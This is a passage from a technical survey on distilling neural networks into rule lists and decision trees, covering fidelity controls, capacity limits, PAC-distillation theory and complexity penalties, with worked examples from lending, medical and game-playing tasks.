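### Controls for a fidelity claim

The most informative control for a distilled rule model is another rule model of the same form and size, trained on the true labels with the same amount of search. If both agree with the network equally well, training on the network's outputs added little to the distilled model's agreement.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves rule sets by mutation and selection, keeping those that best match a network's classes. As a baseline, it runs the same algorithm on the true labels. The paper reports accuracy but not agreement with the network, though agreement can be worked out from accuracy for one breast-cancer experiment. The network classified every held-out case from the middle of the data range correctly, so on those cases a rule set agrees with the network exactly when it is right. The distilled rules agreed with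 the network on 94.7% of these cases, and the label-trained rules, which had never seen the network's outputs, agreed on 94.4%. The two kinds of rule set were broadly similar in size, with about 39 and 48 conditions. On its own, the 94.7% agreement is therefore little evidence that distillation copied the network, because rules trained only on labels came within 0.3 points of it.

The same experiment shows how much the choice of inputs matters. On cases with extreme values, which the network had not trained on, the network was 75.9% accurate and the distilled rules were 90.9% accurate, so the two disagreed on at least 15% of these cases. Kodavanti and colleagues present the higher accuracy as a strength of the rules, and it is one if the rules replace the network. But an auditor who used the rules to predict what the network does with these unusual patients would be wrong in at least that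 share of cases.

Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rules without the original data, by drawing random inputs within each feature's range and using the network to label them. Agreement with the network on the ordinary held-out cases fell from 94.7% to 92.7%. Random inputs include many combinations of values that no real patient has, and a small rule set that fits them has less capacity left for the real ones. Random inputs may still be the right test of how the network behaves on inputs nobody has collected.

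To test whether the rules reflect this particular network, one can train a second network from a different random start, distil it with the same settings, and measure how often its rules agree with the first network. If the first network's own rules agree with it on 92% of cases and the second network's rules agree with it on 91%, the rules mostly describe what both networks learned. Any claim about a quirk of the first network is then supported only by the difference of one percentage point.

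Both comparisons need held-out inputs, because a rule that covers three training cases can match the teacher on all three by luck. The test set must also be large enough, since with 300 held-out cases and 90% agreement, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 points, more than many of the differences above. Testing both students on the same inputs helps, because the comparison then depends only on inputs where exactly one of them matches the teacher. *J-Miner* (2026), which extracts compact rules from language-model classifiers, applies such a paired test to 3,300 held-out inputs. Its rules agreed with the classifiers on an average of 93.3% of inputs over six tasks, compared with 92.8% for plain distillation. The difference was not significant on any task.

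The rules are easy to test on inputs from outside the usual distribution, because the frozen network can label any input. Suppose the rules and the network disagree about every applicant with a short credit history and agree about all others. If applicants with a short credit history make up 2% of the test set, agreement is 98%. If the lender moves into a market where they make up 30%, agreement falls to 70%, even though neither model has changed.

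Changing ordinary inputs can reveal differences between the network and the rule model that don't show up on a fixed test set. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares how two models' outputs respond to the same changes, which requires only their output probabilities. It warns that two models can agree on their predictions while depending on different parts of the input. For a lending model, one could raise each applicant's income by a fixed amount and check whether the network's and the rule model's default probabilities change together. If income and credit history are closely linked in the records, rules that test only credit history could match a network that relies on income. The mismatch would appear only when income or credit history is changed without the other.

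## Capacity: which networks a short rule model can copy

A rule model may match its teacher poorly because no rule model of that size could do better, the transfer set is too small, the search missed the best rules, or discretisation damaged the learned rules. Allowing more rules helps only with the first problem, so the cause is worth identifying before adding rules.

### Four parts of the shortfall

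Let $L(q)$ be a rule model's average KL divergence from the teacher over all the inputs of interest, not just the transfer set. For a given form and maximum size, compare four models:

- $q_{\text{best}}$ has the lowest possible $L$.
- $q_{\text{fit}}$ has the lowest average KL on the transfer set.
- $q_{\text{found}}$ is the model that the training algorithm returns.
- $q_{\text{crisp}}$ is the same model after discretisation.

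The final loss then splits exactly into four parts:

$$L(q_{\text{crisp}}) = \underbrace{L(q_{\text{best}})}_{\text{capacity}} + \underbrace{L(q_{\text{fit}}) - L(q_{\text{best}})}_{\text{transfer set}} + \underbrace{L(q_{\text{found}}) - L(q_{\text{fit}})}_{\text{search}} + \underbrace{L(q_{\text{crisp}}) - L(q_{\text{found}})}_{\text{discretisation}}$$

Suppose the four losses are 0.03, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.12 nats. Capacity then accounts for 0.03 of the final 0.12, the transfer set for 0.01, the search for 0.05 and discretisation for 0.03. A better search would help more than a longer rule list. (The last two parts can be negative. For example, a search that stops early may avoid rules that fit only quirks of the transfer set.)

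The effect of discretisation is the easiest to measure. One scores the soft and crisp rules on the same held-out inputs and takes the difference, as Baugh and colleagues did with F1 scores. To estimate the effect of the transfer set, one can have the teacher label twice as many inputs, retrain the student and measure how far the held-out loss falls.

Search error is harder to measure because the best rule model is usually unknown, though an exact solver can find it on small problems. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) uses a solver for logical constraints to minimise the total number of literals directly. RIPPER, a fast heuristic rule learner, was also accurate, but its rule sets tended to be much larger. Someone who saw only RIPPER's output would overestimate how many rules the task needs. Larger problems need the test with a known rule list as teacher, because even neural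 students with the same architecture as their teacher often fail to match it perfectly, although a perfect match exists.

An exact solver also gives the capacity part. Without a solver, the best student found by any method gives an upper limit on that part. This matters when researchers distil a network into a restricted class of models to test whether a hypothesised structure is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour, as *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) proposes. A close match shows that the structure is enough, but a poor match counts against the hypothesis only if the other three parts are small.

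A large random forest copied the power-grid controller less closely than a small tree did, so capacity was probably not the problem. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* suggests that noisy labels were the cause. The controller samples actions from its probabilities, and the students learned from three sampled actions per state. If the controller gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, at least two of the three samples will be the less likely action 35% of the time. The forest may have blurred these inconsistent labels, while the small tree settled on the most common actions. Training on the controller's full probabilities would have avoided this noise.

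### How many rules a majority vote needs

Capacity depends on how rules combine as well as on how many there are. Take nine binary inputs and a network with a single neuron, which answers "yes" when at least five inputs are 1:

$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_9 - 4.5 > 0$$

An OR of ANDs needs 126 rules to express this, one for each way of choosing five inputs out of nine. Each input pattern with exactly five ones must satisfy some rule. If that rule left out one of those five inputs, it would still hold after that input changed to 0, when only four ones remain and the answer should be "no". The rule must therefore require all five, so each of the 126 patterns needs its own rule.

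Parity is even harder to copy with a short rule model. A parity function outputs "yes" when the number of ones is odd, so changing any input changes the output. Each rule must therefore test all nine inputs, and it covers only one pattern. Half of the 512 patterns have an odd number of ones, so the model needs 256 rules of nine literals each.

If rules add votes, nine rules are enough to compute the majority of nine inputs. The score starts at $-4.5w$, for any positive $w$, and each rule adds $w$ if its input is 1. The total is positive exactly when at least five inputs are 1. If the neuron outputs the probability $\sigma(w(\sum_i x_i - 4.5))$, the nine rules reproduce it exactly, so the KL divergence is zero.

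Summing the votes of several rules does not help with parity unless some rules test all nine inputs. A rule that tests eight or fewer matches as many odd patterns as even ones, because flipping an untested input changes the parity but not whether the rule matches. If all 512 patterns are equally common, the best model that sums votes from such rules gives every pattern a probability of 0.5, however many rules it has. Its loss against a teacher that is certain of its answers is ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

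| Function of nine inputs | OR of ANDs | Decision tree | One-literal rules with added votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 126 rules | 252 leaves | 9 rules |
| Parity | 256 rules | 512 leaves | impossible |

With TREPAN's "at least m of n" splits, a tree needs only one split for majority.

Approximate copies can need far fewer rules than exact ones. For majority on 101 inputs, an exact OR of ANDs needs about 2 × 10²⁹ rules. *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority* (2009) proves that if the rules may be wrong on a fixed share of input patterns, the number needed grows only as the exponential of a multiple of √n, where n is the number of inputs. For 101 inputs, √n is about 10. Allowing errors helps less with parity. Yang and Tan (2020), in *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form*, give a size of $2^{(1-2\epsilon)n}$ for an error rate of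 ε, which is still about 2 × 10²⁴ rules for 101 inputs and 10% errors.

Dropping very long rules often changes little. According to *Sharper bounds on the Fourier concentration of DNFs* (2021), removing all rules with more than $\log_2(s/\epsilon)$ literals from an OR of $s$ rules changes its answer on at most a share $\epsilon$ of patterns. For 100 rules and a tolerance of 1%, these are the rules with 14 or more literals. A rule with 14 literals holds for one pattern in 16,384, so 100 such rules cover less than 1% of patterns.

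All these approximations treat every pattern as equally common, but in real records, conditions such as low income, low savings and a missed payment tend to occur together. A rule with 14 literals may therefore cover many people, so its coverage on real inputs is a better guide to whether it can be removed.

### Slanted boundaries

With numerical inputs, a neuron usually adds several features together, so its decision boundary is slanted. A rule that compares each feature with a threshold only has boundaries parallel to the axes and must approximate the slant with steps.

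*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) bounds the error that the steps introduce. Suppose each of $d$ features is divided into $B$ bins and rules can test only the bin edges. For networks with reasonably regular boundaries, the best rule list then disagrees with the network on a share of inputs that shrinks at least as fast as $1/B$.

Suppose there are two features, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network answers "yes" when their sum is at least 1. The grid has $B^2$ cells, and the boundary cuts $B$ of them in half along the diagonal. Whichever answer the rules give for one of these cells, half of it is wrong. The disagreement rate is therefore

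$$B \times \frac{1}{2B^2} = \frac{1}{2B}$$

or 5% with 10 bins and 0.5% with 100.

The number of cells needed for this precision grows exponentially with the number of features. In $d$ dimensions, with $B$ bins per feature, a slanted boundary crosses on the order of $B^{d-1}$ cells. With 10 bins per feature, that is about ten cells for two features and on the order of ten million for eight. Garrido-Merchán checked both rates numerically in two, three and four dimensions and found close agreement.

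The paper's abstract gives $B^{d-1}$ as a minimum number of rules, but the proof counts cells, and one rule can cover many cells. In the two-feature example, an unordered rule set needs a number of rules proportional to $B$, by much the same argument as for majority votes. An ordered list can also use rules that output "no", so getting from a cell count to a rule count for ordered lists requires a further argument.

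### A controller rewritten in Prolog

In the same July 2026 paper, Garrido-Merchán distils frozen game-playing networks into Prolog, a logic programming language. The student copies only the teacher's most probable action, so the loss is disagreement instead of KL divergence.

The student is an ordered list of first-order clauses, which are rules that can contain variables. For example, a single clause can cover all four directions by moving the agent in direction D if D leads towards the key. A greedy algorithm builds the list, scoring each candidate clause by its coverage times its precision on the states the list doesn't yet handle. It can add up to three literals to make a clause more specific.

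In tasks such as CartPole and LunarLander, the inputs are positions, angles and speeds, so the clauses reduce to threshold tests. Agreement exceeded 95% with eight bins on CartPole, which has four features, but levelled off near 78% on LunarLander, which has eight features, even with 12 bins. The lists grew from nine clauses to about 120 on CartPole and from 20 to about 300 on LunarLander. These clause counts are far below the millions of cells in the theory, partly because the greedy search doesn't label every cell.

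LunarLander also shows how much the transfer set can matter. Garrido-Merchán first trained lists only on states that the teacher had visited. These lists crashed the lander at every resolution and scored between −467 and −240. The next version used DAgger, which runs the student, has the teacher label the states the student reaches, and retrains on the enlarged set. With DAgger, the lists scored from −201 with two bins to 155 with 12, compared with the teacher's 221. Both versions used the same form of rules, so the improvement came from better training states.

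Ordinary decision trees did better than the Prolog lists on CartPole. Averaged over all resolutions, the lists scored 78.5 points less than trees grown with CART, a standard algorithm, and 76.2 less than trees from VIPER, which gives more weight to important states. The lists scored lower than the trees for all 15 teachers, but they beat an unordered set of voting rules over the same predicates by 59 points.

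The loss more likely comes from the greedy search, the limit of three literals and the smaller size of the lists than from the list form. Garrido-Merchán attributes it to the list form because a list cannot share tests between rules as a tree can. But any decision tree can be rewritten as a rule list with one rule per leaf, and the paper proves that threshold lists can assign any action to any cell of the grid. The choice of thresholds does not seem to explain the loss either, because using thresholds like those in a tree lowered the CartPole score by a further 48 points on average. The comparison is therefore probably weak evidence about what rule lists can express.

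### From disagreement to lost return

On CartPole, a nine-clause list chose the same action as the network in about 90% of held-out states but scored about 210 points, against the network's 490. How much a disagreement lowers the score depends on the state in which it happens.

Garrido-Merchán studies this in KeyDoor, a small game in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. It has only 16,944 reachable states, so exact calculation is possible. The quantity of interest is the return, the total reward when a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one. A general bound on the lost return is

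$$J_T - J_S \le \frac{2R_{\max}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $J_T$ and $J_S$ are the returns of the teacher and the student, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in one step, and ε is the share of the teacher's discounted time spent in states where the two disagree. In KeyDoor, γ and $R_{\max}$ are both 0.99, so an ε of 5% gives a bound of 990, which is useless because no player can earn more than 1.

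The advantage-gap certificate replaces the worst case with the actual cost of each disagreement. It starts from an exact identity:

$$J_T - J_S = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s \in D} d(s)\,A(s)$$

$D$ is the set of states where student and teacher disagree, and $d(s)$ is the share of discounted time that the teacher spends in state $s$. $A(s)$ is the gain in return from taking the teacher's action once in that state and then following the student. If the teacher spends 2% of its time in a state and its action there would gain 0.05, the disagreement reduces the return by 0.02 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 0.10. If the gain is only 0.001, the reduction is 0.002. The certificate adds up the absolute values of these reductions.

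Six-clause lists chose a different action from their fully trained teachers 5% of the time. The certificate bounded the difference in return at 0.073, which equalled the true difference and was typically about 13,700 times tighter than the general bound. The list's action was at least as good as the teacher's wherever the two differed, so the 0.073 was a gain for the list. For lists distilled from teachers whose training stopped early, the bound was 0.739 and the true difference was 0.366.

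The certificate requires a complete model of the game and the student's exact value in every state. Anyone who has these can calculate the student's return directly, so the certificate is more useful for finding which disagreements lower that return than for bounding the total loss.

A further stage edits the rules and keeps an edit only if it raises the exact return. This brought the lists distilled from the undertrained teachers to the best possible return in 14 of 15 runs, but it also slightly raised their disagreement with the teacher, from 29% to 32%.

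### When the network makes the rules easier to find

Even if a small tree can copy a network exactly, someone still has to find it. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, formalises this task as PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". An algorithm receives a network $f$ and $n$ random inputs from an unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and returns a model $g$ from a simpler class. It succeeds if, for every network in the source class and every distribution,

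$$\Pr\Big[\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(g(x)\neq f(x)\big) \le \epsilon\Big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability is the disagreement rate on new inputs, and the outer probability is over the random draw of the sample. An ordinary PAC-learning algorithm receives only the $n$ labeled inputs, while a distillation algorithm can also run the network on any input and inspect its weights and activations. The definition uses hard labels, so a guarantee of this kind does not bound the KL divergence.

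Running the network on chosen inputs can save a lot of computation. Suppose a network's answer depends on only 5 of 1,000 binary features. Computer scientists conjecture that finding such a function from noisy examples takes on the order of 1,000⁵ (10¹⁵) steps. With access to the network, one can start with two inputs that get different answers and change half of the features on which they differ in one input to match the other. Whether the answer changes shows which half contains a relevant feature, and repeated halving isolates one in about ten queries.

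For decision trees, queries alone are not enough. The problem remains NP-hard, which means that probably no algorithm solves every case efficiently. Boix-Adserà therefore makes an assumption about the inside of the network. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of all its internal activations on input $x$. For every path $S$ that starts at the root of the tree, there must be weights $w_S$ of limited size such that

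$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \mathrm{AND}_S(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

The tree's intermediate steps must be linearly readable from the network's activations. For example, if the tree first tests for a missed payment and then for low income, some weighted sum of the activations must equal 1 when both hold and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm first checks which single literals it can read with a linear probe, which is a fitted weighted sum of the network's activations. It then adds a second literal to each readable one, probes for these conjunctions, and continues one level at a time. Finally, it assembles the readable conjunctions into the tree that agrees best with the network. The search stays manageable because probes with small weights can read only a limited number of different conjunctions from activations of limited size. The running time grows polynomially with the number of features but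 exponentially with the tree's depth, unless all inputs are equally likely.

Boix-Adserà tested a simplified version on networks that had learned random trees over 100 features. At each level, it kept only the conjunctions that were easiest to read. For trees of depth 5, keeping 1,000 conjunctions gave four trees that matched to two decimal places and one that was right on 97% of inputs. These runs probed about 0.02% of the possible conjunctions. Keeping ten gave trees that were right on 69% to 81% of inputs. Since a tree of the right size always existed, the lower scores come from the search, not from capacity.

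If the assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies. The probe may reject a conjunction that belongs to the tree, and the search then never reaches the branches below it. A small tree may still exist, and another method may find it, so a failed search does not prove that the network is too complex for a small tree to copy.

In theory, with unlimited computation, $\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ inputs are enough for distillation if every network in the source class has a perfect copy in the target class. For 1% disagreement ($\epsilon = 0.01$) and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), that is about 300 inputs. When the goal is to match the best imperfect copy instead, some target classes need a number of inputs that grows with the number of possible inputs.

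Short rule lists are usually imperfect copies, but there are relatively few of them. For lists of five two-literal rules and a default, built from 20 predicates, a standard bound guarantees with 95% confidence that about 33,000 inputs are enough to find a list within five percentage points of the best one. The network can label all of these inputs, but someone has to collect realistic ones.

Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, extend the theory to computations that repeat a local rule across a graph. They prove that even a simple computation of this kind, checking whether two given points are connected directly or through one intermediate point, needs a decision tree whose size grows faster than any polynomial in the number of points.

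For the same question with 20 points, a rule set needs one rule for the direct link and 18 two-literal rules, one for each possible intermediate point. A tree needs at least 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, leaves, because each path to a "no" leaf must identify a missing link on all 18 indirect routes, and either of a route's two links could be the missing one.

Le and Weber instead distil into a graph neural network whose local rule is a decision tree. They need a similar assumption about linear readability, and their algorithm is efficient only for small, fixed numbers of points and shallow trees. Their experiments give the assumption mixed support. For local trees of depth 2 and 3, the probes had average squared test errors of 0.21 and 0.33, where always guessing 0.5 would score 0.25. At depths 4 and 5, the errors were below 0.10.

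At depth 2, the original network was perfectly accurate and the student class contained the exact answer. The distilled models still reached only 74% to 76% accuracy, even when the algorithm probed every candidate. The remaining error must have come from the later steps, which kept a limited number of candidates and estimated agreement from samples.

These results concern networks that have learned a simple function. Boix-Adserà thinks decision trees and very small circuits are almost certainly too limited to copy a large language model, partly because the language model memorises too much information.

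### The choice of predicates

The number of rules needed to express a function can depend on which predicates the rules may use. If "at least five of the nine inputs are 1" is a predicate, majority takes one rule instead of 126. If "income plus savings exceeds 50,000" is a predicate, a slanted boundary between income and savings takes one rule instead of several that approximate it with a staircase.

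Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study this dependence for decision trees in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024). They fix a yes-or-no function and a reasonably simple family of predicates, and they prove that exactly one of three cases holds:

- For some distribution of inputs, trees over these predicates cannot get arbitrarily close to the function.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close for every distribution, but no formula based on the desired accuracy limits the depth they need.
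- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

A ball can fall into any of the three cases, depending on the predicates and the inputs. If the predicates test only one coordinate, no tree can tell where an input lies along the other axes. If they can make flat cuts in any direction, a tree can approximate the ball, but it probably needs more depth as inputs get closer to the surface. If a thin shell around the surface contains no inputs, the surface of a many-sided solid fits inside that shell, and a tree of fixed depth can describe the solid.

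A slanted boundary falls into the second case of Bressan and colleagues' criterion when each rule condition compares a single feature to a threshold. Adding rules brings the rule model closer to the network, but no fixed number of rules is enough for every set of inputs. Adding the right predicate moves the boundary into the third case. These results show which trees exist, but not how to find them.

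Garrido-Merchán's experiments on DoorKey, a larger key-and-door game, show the effect of vocabulary in practice. The teachers learned on an 8×8 grid, and the students ran on other grid sizes without retraining. The table gives typical returns over 15 teachers:

| Model | Median size | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 16×16 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | 12,038 parameters | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
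| Prolog list, relational predicates | 9 clauses | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| CART tree, relational predicates | 17 leaves | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| CART tree, cell coordinates | 359 leaves | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |

Relational predicates describe the agent's situation, such as whether it is facing the key. Both the Prolog list and the tree that used them worked on new grids. The tree that tested coordinates, such as whether the agent's column is at least 5, was about 20 times larger and failed completely on the new grids. The choice between a list and a tree hardly mattered for transfer. The Prolog list transferred as well as the relational tree, although it agreed with the teacher on 91% of states in the original grid and the tree agreed on 99%.

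The list is simple partly because its predicates contain some of the computation. One predicate searches the grid, avoiding walls and the locked door, and returns the next step on a shortest path to the key, the door or the goal. Garrido-Merchán wrote this predicate by hand, and the distillation algorithm could not have invented it. In the KeyDoor game, the list has eight clauses, but the full program has 133 lines, including the path search and the other predicate definitions.

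A learned predicate can hide more complexity, because its definition is a network. DeRAN's concepts are learned predicates of this kind, and its rules lost much of their reward without them. In the extreme case, the predicate is "the teacher predicts default", and a single rule copies the teacher perfectly, but all of the teacher's complexity remains inside the predicate. Rule counts are therefore comparable between two students only if both use the same predicates or the counts include the complexity of the predicates' definitions.

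## Penalties that favour few predicates

Penalising size can shrink a rule model a great deal with little loss of agreement or accuracy. When Kodavanti and colleagues added a low condition count as a second objective, their breast-cancer rule sets shrank from an average of about 39 conditions to 1.5, while agreement with the network on ordinary held-out cases stayed at 94.7%. On heart-disease data, the same change cut the average from 132 conditions to 7 and lowered accuracy only from 90.0% to 89.3%.

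Their algorithm keeps a range of rule sets of different sizes. Most other methods penalise complexity and return only one model, and which model they return depends on what they penalise.

### Rules, literals and distinct predicates

Suppose an algorithm has found three rule sets that label exactly the same applicants in the transfer set as high-risk. A rule set gives an applicant this label if any of its rules holds.

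| Rule set | Rules | Literals | Distinct predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| renting AND under 25 AND no savings AND temporary job AND recent move | **1** | 5 | 5 |
| bankruptcy; eviction; payday loan; unpaid fine | 4 | **4** | 4 |
| missed payment AND low income; missed payment AND short history; low income AND short history | 3 | 6 | **3** |

A penalty on each rule selects the first set, however long its single rule is. A penalty on each literal selects the four short rules. A penalty on each distinct predicate selects the last set, because "missed payment" adds to the penalty only once, however often the model uses it.

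Penalising distinct predicates makes sense if someone has to define, measure or check each one. Penalising literals more closely reflects the work of reading the rules. The rules that Lu and colleagues distilled for 5G handover share one vocabulary, but the printed table has seven literals and seven distinct predicates. The rules compare the target cell's load with 0.47 in one branch and 0.42 in another, and its signal quality with both 0.58 and 0.63. A penalty on distinct predicates would favour a single threshold for each quantity, which would leave five predicates but still seven literals.

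### The exchange rate

Let $L(S)$ be the lowest average KL that a rule model can reach with the set of predicates $S$. With a price λ per distinct predicate, training minimises

$$L(S) + \lambda\,|S|$$

Adding a predicate raises the second term by λ. If it lowers the average KL by Δ, the total changes by λ − Δ, so the predicate is worth adding only if Δ is greater than λ. The price is therefore an exchange rate, in nats of average KL per predicate. (Δ is also the extra information that the predicate gives about the teacher's output.)

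In the two-feature lending example, testing $a$ (missed payment) lowers the average KL from 0.333 to 0.051 nats, and adding $b$ (low income) lowers it to zero. The model therefore keeps $b$ if the penalty per predicate is 0.03 nats, but drops it if the penalty is 0.1. Any penalty between 0.051 and 0.282 gives the model that tests only $a$, and a higher penalty leaves no predicates.

At a price of 0.03, it still matters whether the charge is for literals or for distinct predicates:

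| Rule list | Average KL | Total, charging per literal | Total, charging per distinct predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ → 0.775; otherwise 0.075 | 0.051 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| NOT $a$ → 0.075; $b$ → 0.95; otherwise 0.60 | 0.002 | **0.062** | 0.062 |
| $a$ AND $b$ → 0.95; $a$ → 0.60; $b$ → 0.10; otherwise 0.05 | 0 | 0.120 | **0.060** |

The model keeps $a$ and $b$ under both penalties. With a penalty per distinct predicate, it can also separate the two kinds of applicant who never missed a payment, because reusing $b$ adds no further penalty. With a penalty per literal, that separation adds 0.06 to the penalty and improves the fit by only 0.002.

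The gain is an average over the whole transfer set, so a predicate that matters for only a few inputs must greatly improve the match on them to outweigh its penalty. The gain also depends on the temperature, because a high temperature shrinks the KL divergence, so the same λ penalises each predicate more heavily relative to the gain.

### Learned on-off gates

A count of predicates changes in whole steps, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. DR-Net, the rule network in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, instead multiplies each weight by a random gate that is either 0 or 1, and training adjusts the probability that the gate is 1. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of non-zero weights, which is a smooth substitute for the exact count (the L0 norm).

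DR-Net defines complexity as the number of rules plus the number of literals in them. If $\pi_j$ is the probability that rule $j$ stays in the model and $\pi_{ij}$ the probability that the rule includes feature $i$, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\pi_j\Big(1+\sum_i \pi_{ij}\Big)$$

where $m$ is the number of rules available. A rule with $\pi_j = 0.9$ and literal probabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.1 adds 0.9 × 2.9 = 2.61 to the sum. A rule with three certain literals but $\pi_j = 0.1$ adds only 0.4, because it will probably disappear.

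DR-Net's experiments used 50 available rules, so after division by $m$, a λ of 0.01 adds a penalty of only 0.0002 nats per literal. Using the same λ in a method without this division would make the penalty 50 times larger.

On a dataset of adults' incomes, DR-Net reached 83.0% accuracy with a complexity of 86, while a competing method based on integer programming reached 82.7% with a complexity of 120. The published averages imply that DR-Net used about six rules with 13.5 conditions each, and its competitor about 25 rules with fewer than four conditions each. DR-Net's model is smaller by its own complexity measure, but a rule with 13 conditions is hard to understand. On a credit-risk dataset, DR-Net had a complexity of only 13.8 and an accuracy of 69.7%, compared with 70.6% for a deep network. All these models learned from true labels, so the results do not show how small a rule set can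 be and still match a teacher.

### L1 penalties and lost confidence

An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. It can set weights to exactly zero without gates, but it also shrinks the remaining weights.

Take a rule model that adds votes to the log-odds, and let $s$ be the share of the transfer set that one crisp rule covers. Let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be the teacher's and the student's average probabilities on those inputs. Raising the rule's weight changes the KL loss at a rate of $s(\bar q - \bar p)$ and the penalty at a rate of λ, if the weight is positive. At the optimum the two rates cancel, so

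$$\bar p - \bar q = \frac{\lambda}{s}$$

The penalty makes the student's average lower than the teacher's, and the gap is larger for rules that cover few inputs. Without the penalty, the two averages would be equal.

In the lending example, suppose one rule tests $a$, another tests $b$, and the baseline is not penalised. At λ = 0.06, the L1 penalty removes $b$ and keeps $a$, as a fixed penalty of 0.06 per predicate would. But $a$ covers half of the applicants, so the student's probability for them is 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 too low. The student predicts 0.655 instead of 0.775 for applicants who missed a payment, and 0.195 instead of 0.075 for the others. The average KL is 0.097 nats instead of 0.051, and the student's mean entropy rises from 0.400 to 0.569.

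The remedy is to use the L1 penalty only to select rules, then refit their weights without it after training. This restores 0.775 and 0.075. Without the refit, one may blame the rules for a loss that the penalty caused.

The L1 coefficient λ is also in different units, nats per unit of weight. In this example, $a$ enters the model when λ is below 0.175, and $b$ enters when λ is below 0.05. Neither threshold equals the amount by which its predicate lowers the KL divergence.

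*Logic Explained Networks* (2021) combines an L1 penalty with pruning. The networks take readable concepts as inputs, each with a value between 0 and 1. After training, one pruning method adds up the strength of the connections leaving each concept, divides each total by the largest total, and drops every concept that scores below 0.5. Another keeps a fixed number of connections into each neuron, between two and nine, but this reduced accuracy sharply. The remaining concepts form a truth table, and each row with a positive output becomes a rule.

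These networks can learn from labels or copy another classifier. To copy one, they use the same cross-entropy loss with the classifier's outputs in place of the labels. That substitution would turn most label-trained methods in this area into distillation methods.

### Entropy over concepts

An L1 penalty may leave some weight on irrelevant concepts. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, make the concepts compete instead. For each class, they add up the absolute weights leaving concept $j$ to get a relevance score $\gamma_j$, turn the scores into shares, and charge for the entropy of the shares:

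$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\gamma_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma_k/\tau}}, \qquad \text{penalty} = -\lambda\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$$

The penalty is zero when one concept has the whole share and largest when all concepts have equal shares. The network multiplies each input by its share divided by the largest share, so concepts with small shares have little effect. The rules include only concepts whose share is at least half of the largest.

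This penalty applies to distinct predicates within each class, because a selected concept can appear in any number of rules without increasing it. Each additional concept adds less to the penalty as the model grows. With $k$ equally important concepts the entropy is $\ln k$, so going from one concept to two adds 0.69λ, while going from four to five adds 0.22λ.

The temperature τ also affects which concepts can appear in the rules. Relevance scores of 3, 2 and 1 give relative shares of 1, 0.37 and 0.14 at τ = 1, so only the first concept passes the cutoff. At τ = 2 the shares are 1, 0.61 and 0.37, and two concepts pass. A concept that fails the cutoff can still influence the network, so the rules may not match even the network they came from. The extracted formulas matched their own network's predictions 79% of the time on held-out intensive-care patients and 99.9% of the time on bird species.

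The penalty barely reduced accuracy. On birds, the entropy-based network scored 93.0%, compared with 93.1% for an ordinary neural network and 81.6% for a decision tree. These networks learned from true labels too.

### Description length

The penalty on predicates can be calculated from description length instead of chosen by hand. The rule list is treated as part of a message, in which the sender first describes the rules and then uses the rules' probabilities to encode the classes. A predicate is worth including if it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first.

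To apply this to distillation, draw one class for each of $N$ inputs from the teacher's soft label. Encoding these classes with the student's probabilities takes, on average, $N$ times the average KL more nats than encoding them with the teacher's own. Picking one of $M$ predicates and stating whether it is negated takes $\ln(2M)$ nats, so the price per literal is

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(2M)}{N}$$

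With 100 predicates, this penalty is 0.0053 nats for 1,000 inputs and 0.000053 nats for 100,000. It shrinks because a gain measured on a larger sample is less likely to be due to chance. A frozen teacher can label as many inputs as someone can collect, so the penalty can become almost zero. Description length therefore helps exclude chance patterns but does little to keep the rules short enough to read.

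The coding scheme also determines whether the penalty depends only on the number of literals or also on the number of distinct predicates. For example, if a model has 20 literals but only five distinct predicates, naming a predicate from the full 100 for each literal takes 20 × 4.6 = 92 nats, ignoring negation. If the message first lists the five predicates and then picks each literal's predicate from that list, it takes 5 × 4.6 + 20 × 1.6 = 55 nats. The second scheme rewards reuse, but each literal still adds to the penalty.

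### Short rules without a price

*Neural Rule Lists* (Xu, Walter and Vreeken, 2025) trains its model, NeuRules, on true labels, with no explicit penalty for predicates. NeuRules learns thresholds, rules and their order together, and relies on the form of its soft AND to keep the rules short.

Each predicate in a rule has a weight, and a weight of zero removes the predicate. In an earlier version of this soft AND, one false predicate made the rule's activation zero and also stopped its weights from learning. NeuRules adds a small slack ε. If one predicate with weight $w$ is false and all the others are true, the activation is

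$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + w}$$

With ε = 0.001 and $w$ = 1, the activation is about 0.001, which is close to zero, but its slope is not zero. Lowering the weight raises the activation, which rises much faster as the weight approaches zero.

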